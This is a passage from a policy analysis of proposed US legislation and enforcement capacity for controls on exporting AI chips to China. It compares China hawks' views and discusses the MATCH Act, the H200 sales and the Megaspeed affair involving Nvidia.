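The bill would provide some money for this by putting an amount equal to the fines collected into a new fund, which could keep at least $100 million at the end of each year. After paying informants, the Commerce Department could spend the money on enforcement without asking appropriators again. The fund would provide some of the extra money Singleton wants, but not reliably, since the bureau imposed only $10 million in civil penalties in 2024. It could also tempt officials to pursue rich companies that will pay fines rather than smugglers who won't.

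### Ten years instead of five

Investigators currently have five years from a violation to bring a case. *H.R. 8202* (Mackenzie and Castro, 2026) would give them ten. Mackenzie's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would count the period for civil penalties from the date of the violation. The Senate version, *To provide for a ten-year statute of limitations for export control violations* (Husted and Warner, 2026), would count the period for criminal charges from the latest date of the violation behind the indictment, which would help prosecutors when a scheme lasts for years.

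Tracing a sale through shell companies uses up this time. An informant might come forward two years after the sale of a server that passed through four companies in different countries. If investigators needed a year to obtain each company's records, they would finish six years after the sale, a year too late under the present law. With a ten-year limit, they would have four years to spare.

Companies that want to settle can agree to extend the deadline, which may be why the bureau could act on such old transactions in recent cases. It settled with Applied Materials more than five years after the first illegal shipment, and with Bosch nearly six years after its first sale. A smuggler hiding behind a shell company has no reason to agree, so the longer limit would help most when the defendant refuses to cooperate.

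But late punishment deters less. If the dealer in the example discounts future money at 10 percent a year, a $20 million fine eight years from now is worth only about $9.3 million today, and the break-even chance rises from 10 percent to about 21 percent. A late fine is still better than none, but Congress should not treat a longer deadline as a substitute for hiring enough investigators to finish sooner.

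### Where the bills stand

The informant bill has advanced furthest. Fang (2026) reported in *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program* that the Senate passed its own version without objection on 20 May 2026 and sent it to the House. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the House version, H.R. 6322, by 43 to 1, and the bills on penalties and time limits by 44 to 0 each. None of the three House bills had received a floor vote by June.

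Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner introduced the Senate companion to the time-limit bill on 7 August, and it went to the Banking Committee, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). In June, Kean and Mackenzie had tried a quicker route by submitting their texts as amendments to the House defence bill, though submission does not guarantee a vote. The House passed that bill by 219 to 206 on 22 July, while the Senate was still stalled on its own version, MeriTalk reported. Any of the three measures that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

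## How Singleton compares with other China hawks

China hawks, the analysts and politicians who favour strict limits on China's access to American technology, mostly agree that too many restricted chips reach China, but they disagree about why. In his two statements on the bureau, Singleton stresses its lack of resources. Other hawks blame its culture or the rules it has to enforce, neither of which more money would fix.

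### Too few resources

Singleton's view is closest to that of Gregory Allen of CSIS, who stresses how small the bureau is, and to the criticism in the June 2025 CNAS paper that the government acted too late.

Jack Burnham, Singleton's colleague, also wants more money for the bureau. In FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), he asked Congress to fund closer cooperation between the bureau and the FBI. He also proposed changing the law to strengthen sellers' duty to check their customers before a sale and to limit Chinese firms' access to advanced chips wherever those firms operate. At present, a Chinese company in the United States can buy such chips freely and breaks the law only by exporting them.

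A legal duty would be stronger than voluntary policing, but the bureau would again need staff to audit the checks. The $2.5 billion server case, which Burnham was writing about, shows that more staff alone would not be enough. According to prosecutors, the defendants set out dummy servers with false serial numbers before customs inspections, so inspectors also need the skill to tell a working server from a dummy.

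### The bureau's culture

Some critics think the bureau is unwilling rather than unable to enforce the controls. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former senior Commerce official, and Steve Coonen, who used to review exports to China at the Pentagon, have made this case, as did the Republican majority of the House Foreign Affairs Committee in a 2023 report. They argue that the bureau, which is meant to block dangerous sales, leans towards approval because it is part of a department that promotes trade. If they are right, extra licensing officers might only approve sales faster.

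This diagnosis is hard to test. A high approval rate proves little, because exporters may not apply for licences they expect the bureau to refuse. GAO's example of the five altered licences is better evidence, but it is one small episode.

The obvious remedy for problems with the bureau's culture is to give other departments more say. Singleton did not criticise that culture in either of his statements about the bureau, though in 2025 he wanted other departments to help it track rerouted goods. FDD Action also backed the Interagency Dispute Resolution Act (H.R. 7962) in its summary of his April 2026 briefing with Fedasiuk, as one of several bills meant to stop disputed licences from quietly becoming approvals.

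### The rules themselves

David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute who directed technology policy at the National Security Council, put most of the blame on policy in his June testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026). The administration blocked exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, allowed them in July and approved the much stronger H200 in December. It also wrote an "Affiliates Rule" that would have extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by a listed one, then shelved it after Beijing threatened retaliation.

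More investigators would not have changed those decisions. Feith also complained that additions to the Entity List in 2026 were on track to be the fewest in a decade. A lack of will or a change of policy seems a more likely cause than a staff shortage, because the bureau made 465 additions in 2023 with less money than it has now.

Feith thinks chipmaking equipment may matter most. Finished chips give China computing power today, while the equipment would let it make its own chips later and compete for customers abroad. American firms still sell some of this equipment to China through gaps in the rules, and Dutch and Japanese suppliers sell more.

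His remedy is a package of bills, each aimed at a different route:

- The AI Overwatch Act would write limits on direct chip sales into law and require notice to Congress before sensitive licences.
- The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers build in ways to detect diversion.
- The Remote Access Security Act would cover Chinese firms that rent restricted chips through the cloud.
- The MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment.

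Feith also asked Congress to find out whether the bureau has enough staff, technical expertise and intelligence support. He treats this as an open question, whereas Singleton takes the shortage as given.

Like Singleton and Fedasiuk, Feith argues that large smuggling efforts are a sign of success, of "a policy that is biting". Feith also cited a rough independent estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China. If the median is right, the controls are also failing to stop a large share of the chips they are meant to block.

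Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, has also opposed H200 sales, arguing that they would help China's military. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, wants tighter rules on both chips and equipment. On 5 December, he wrote in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) that he expected Congress to pass three measures by the end of the year, including the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act.

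### Singleton, Fedasiuk and the MATCH Act

Singleton agrees with much of this. On the April call, he supported the MATCH Act because Beijing exploits differences between Washington and its allies. "Export controls only bite if China can't shop around," he said. He also warned against using the controls as a bargaining chip shortly before President Trump's planned trip to Beijing. Trading a lasting advantage for a brief diplomatic gain, he said, would be "an exercise in superpower suicide". The administration had already shelved the Affiliates Rule under Chinese pressure, which is a good example of what worried him.

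Singleton and Fedasiuk jointly recommended writing the controls into law, because a president can waive or reinterpret rules that rest only on executive action. Fedasiuk, who is the one quoted on this point, said it helps when Congress "sets the floor of America's negotiating position". Singleton also wanted Congress to treat the copying of American AI models as a way around the chip controls, and Feith supports a bill against such copying. On the evidence of the April call, Singleton criticizes policy at least as much as he criticizes the bureau's budget.

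Fedasiuk ranks his priorities more clearly, putting the servicing of older lithography machines first. He calls a ban on selling or servicing them "our only way of hamstringing Huawei in the near future". These deep ultraviolet machines print circuits onto silicon wafers. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers imported hundreds of them from the Netherlands in 2023 and 2024, because the controls covered only more advanced models. Engineers then found they could print finer circuits by running each wafer through the machines several times, although this wastes many chips.

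The machines need constant servicing by engineers from ASML, the Dutch company that makes them. The version of the MATCH Act that FDD Action described in April would ban that servicing in China and tighten export controls on the best deep ultraviolet models. It would apply American law to the machines because they contain American parts. FDD Action expected Huawei's machines to become useless within a few years if Washington enforced the ban.

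Such a ban would need fewer investigators than finding smuggled servers does, because a lithography machine costs about $100 million and fills dozens of freight containers, and a single company services all of them. The diplomacy would be harder, since Washington would have to persuade the Dutch government or act against a Dutch company despite that government's objections. Chinese engineers might also learn to maintain the machines without the company's help.

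The ban would affect the chips China makes in future years, while the bureau's investigators can stop servers on their way there now. Congress can pursue both. FDD Action ranked the MATCH Act above enforcement capacity, but Singleton himself has not said how he would rank them.

### Would more staff have helped?

Two events in 2026 can be used to test the argument for giving the bureau more resources. On 31 May the Commerce Department issued guidance that American firms need a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The restriction dated from 2022, but in January 2025 the Biden administration made it part of a broader rule on AI chip exports. The Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025 without formally replacing it. Feith said that for about a year, subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia and Singapore could apparently buy servers full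 of Blackwell chips.

In FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), Burnham read the department's guidance as an admission of failure. The guidance stated the licence requirement but let firms keep using chips they had bought without a licence. His call to revoke access to the chips assumed that the sales were unlawful. But by his own account, the department had never clarified whether the requirement still applied, so some of the sales may have been lawful, in which case investigators would have had no violation to pursue.

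More agents would therefore have made little difference. A better-staffed team of rule writers and data analysts might have noticed the gap sooner, especially as orders from Southeast Asia surged. But political leaders made the original decision and would still have had to act on the warning.

The H200 sales are an even clearer case, because hiring more staff could not have stopped sales that the president had approved. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip in China in return for 25 percent of the revenue. Kessler confirmed on 14 July 2026 that a small quantity had been sold, according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026). In that brief, Burnham argued that even small sales relieve a shortage at leading Chinese firms while Beijing builds up its own chip industry. The revenue share also gives the government a financial reason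 to approve more sales, which is the kind of conflict that critics of the bureau's culture complain about.

Staffing does matter for enforcing the conditions on those sales. Kessler said that the bureau had screened the buyers, refused some orders and required buyers to accept inspections, but he did not say whether any inspections had taken place. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reported that the Commerce Department had approved H200 sales to a firm whose Beijing office appeared vacant and whose owners had links to a blacklisted fund. The report comes from a small news site and needs confirmation. If it is accurate, staff might have stopped the sale by visiting the office and searching ownership records.

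### The Nvidia affair

In November 2026 the argument over smuggling drew in Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. American officials suspected a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, of working for Chinese intelligence, and news reports linked her romantically to Huang. Beijing called the claims a smear. Huang resigned on 12 November, so some articles from that month call him Nvidia's former chief executive. Nvidia announced that its board had voted unanimously to reinstate him on 23 November, and he was chief executive again when he testified to Congress.

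President Trump said the attorney general had found no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. He still wanted Nvidia to keep investigating its own compliance with export controls, according to Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*.

The affair matters to the debate over the bureau mainly because of Megaspeed. Erich Grunewald wrote in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) that the company bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. Officials suspect that some of the chips went to China, which Megaspeed denies.

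McGuire's account of Megaspeed's early days shows how much a careful licensing officer could have found. In November 2023, three weeks after the Commerce Department tightened its controls, a new Singapore company took over Megaspeed. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers or experience in the business, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. But nobody at the bureau had to review its purchases, because on paper it was a Singaporean company and its suppliers needed no licence.

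Castro (2026) writes in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* that officials from the Commerce Department, the bureau's parent, visited a Malaysian site in 2024 and reportedly found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes. The department did not put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List until November 2026, Shilov (2026) reported in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. Inspectors had therefore seen a warning sign about two years earlier. The delay might reflect too few investigators, too little proof or reluctance to act, but the public evidence does not show which.

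In 2025 Nvidia's general counsel called the Commerce official in charge of export controls to ask about the Megaspeed investigation, according to Croucher (2026), in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*. People who doubt the bureau's independence can point to that call. The Justice Department later took over the case. A company may legitimately ask about an investigation, and neither Croucher nor Grunewald showed that the call changed its course. But Nvidia did withhold useful information by giving the department an incomplete account of the chips it had sold to Megaspeed, as Jessica Brandt noted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Three Issues at the Heart of Congress’s Jensen Huang Hearings* (2026).

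According to Cirrone (2026), in *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China*, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that smugglers were "regretfully" getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, and he blamed a supply chain with many layers. He had earlier said there was no evidence of diversion. Senators pressed him on how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, but McGuire found his answers evasive.

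Hawks have mostly responded by asking for stricter rules and for more from Nvidia. McGuire saw "a massive compliance failure" at the company and a warning against leaving enforcement to private firms. He also wanted investigators to trace how many chips went to each data centre in Southeast Asia. That would be slow work across several countries, and it would require the investigators that Singleton wants to fund. Michael Groen, a retired Marine general, argued in *Megaspeed Proves Congress Must Act on Chip Security* (2026), an article listed by RealClearPolitics, that Congress should act on the security of the chips themselves. Nvidia has already promised to hire a chief compliance officer and to make customers run software that tracks where its products are. Singleton does not appear to have commented publicly on the affair.

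The bureau responded more broadly on 16 November with an interim rule on advanced chips and remote access, which the law firm Wiley described in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). According to McGuire, exporters now need a licence to send AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and Chinese firms may no longer rent large numbers of chips they cannot buy. Grunewald had estimated that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together made up almost half of China's AI computing power. Much of the remote access was legal before the rule, so investigators could not have stopped it.

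The rule will also add to the bureau's work. A company like Megaspeed would now need a licence, but the bureau will spot a suspicious buyer only if an officer has time to look into its ownership and finances. Singleton's appeal for enforcement funding does not clearly cover this, even though the bureau's licensing side has barely grown in a decade.

### A coalition for funding

Some people who want better enforcement don't want more restrictions. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, accepts that the United States should keep advanced chips from China's military, but he opposes sweeping new controls and prefers targeted enforcement. He argues mainly that broad restrictions would help Beijing get Chinese firms to stop buying American chips, which it already wants. In November 2025, for example, Beijing reportedly told state-funded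 data centres to use domestic chips.

Castro worries that the Remote Access Security Act could burden legitimate cloud services, and that the AI Overwatch Act would expose sales that meet existing rules to political uncertainty. He is also wary of the Chip Security Act. FDD Action wants Congress to attach the AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts to the annual defence bill, so the two sides disagree sharply over new rules. Both can much more easily accept more inspectors and better data, which make existing rules work without necessarily blocking lawful sales. The lopsided committee vote for the STRENGTH Act suggests that many members of Congress agree.

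Castro has not necessarily endorsed a larger budget for the bureau, however, since targeted enforcement could also mean moving existing agents to chip cases. Hawks such as Feith want a stronger bureau to enforce stricter rules, while opponents of those rules could offer more funding as a substitute for them. Singleton therefore has a reason to keep the requests for more staff and for the MATCH Act separate, so that lawmakers can agree on staff without first agreeing on the act, and don't use a vote for more staff as an excuse to reject it.

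The bureau could still end up worse off if Congress passes the bills that McGuire expects while a stopgap law holds spending at the 2026 level, because it would have new rules to enforce before it could hire many people to do so.
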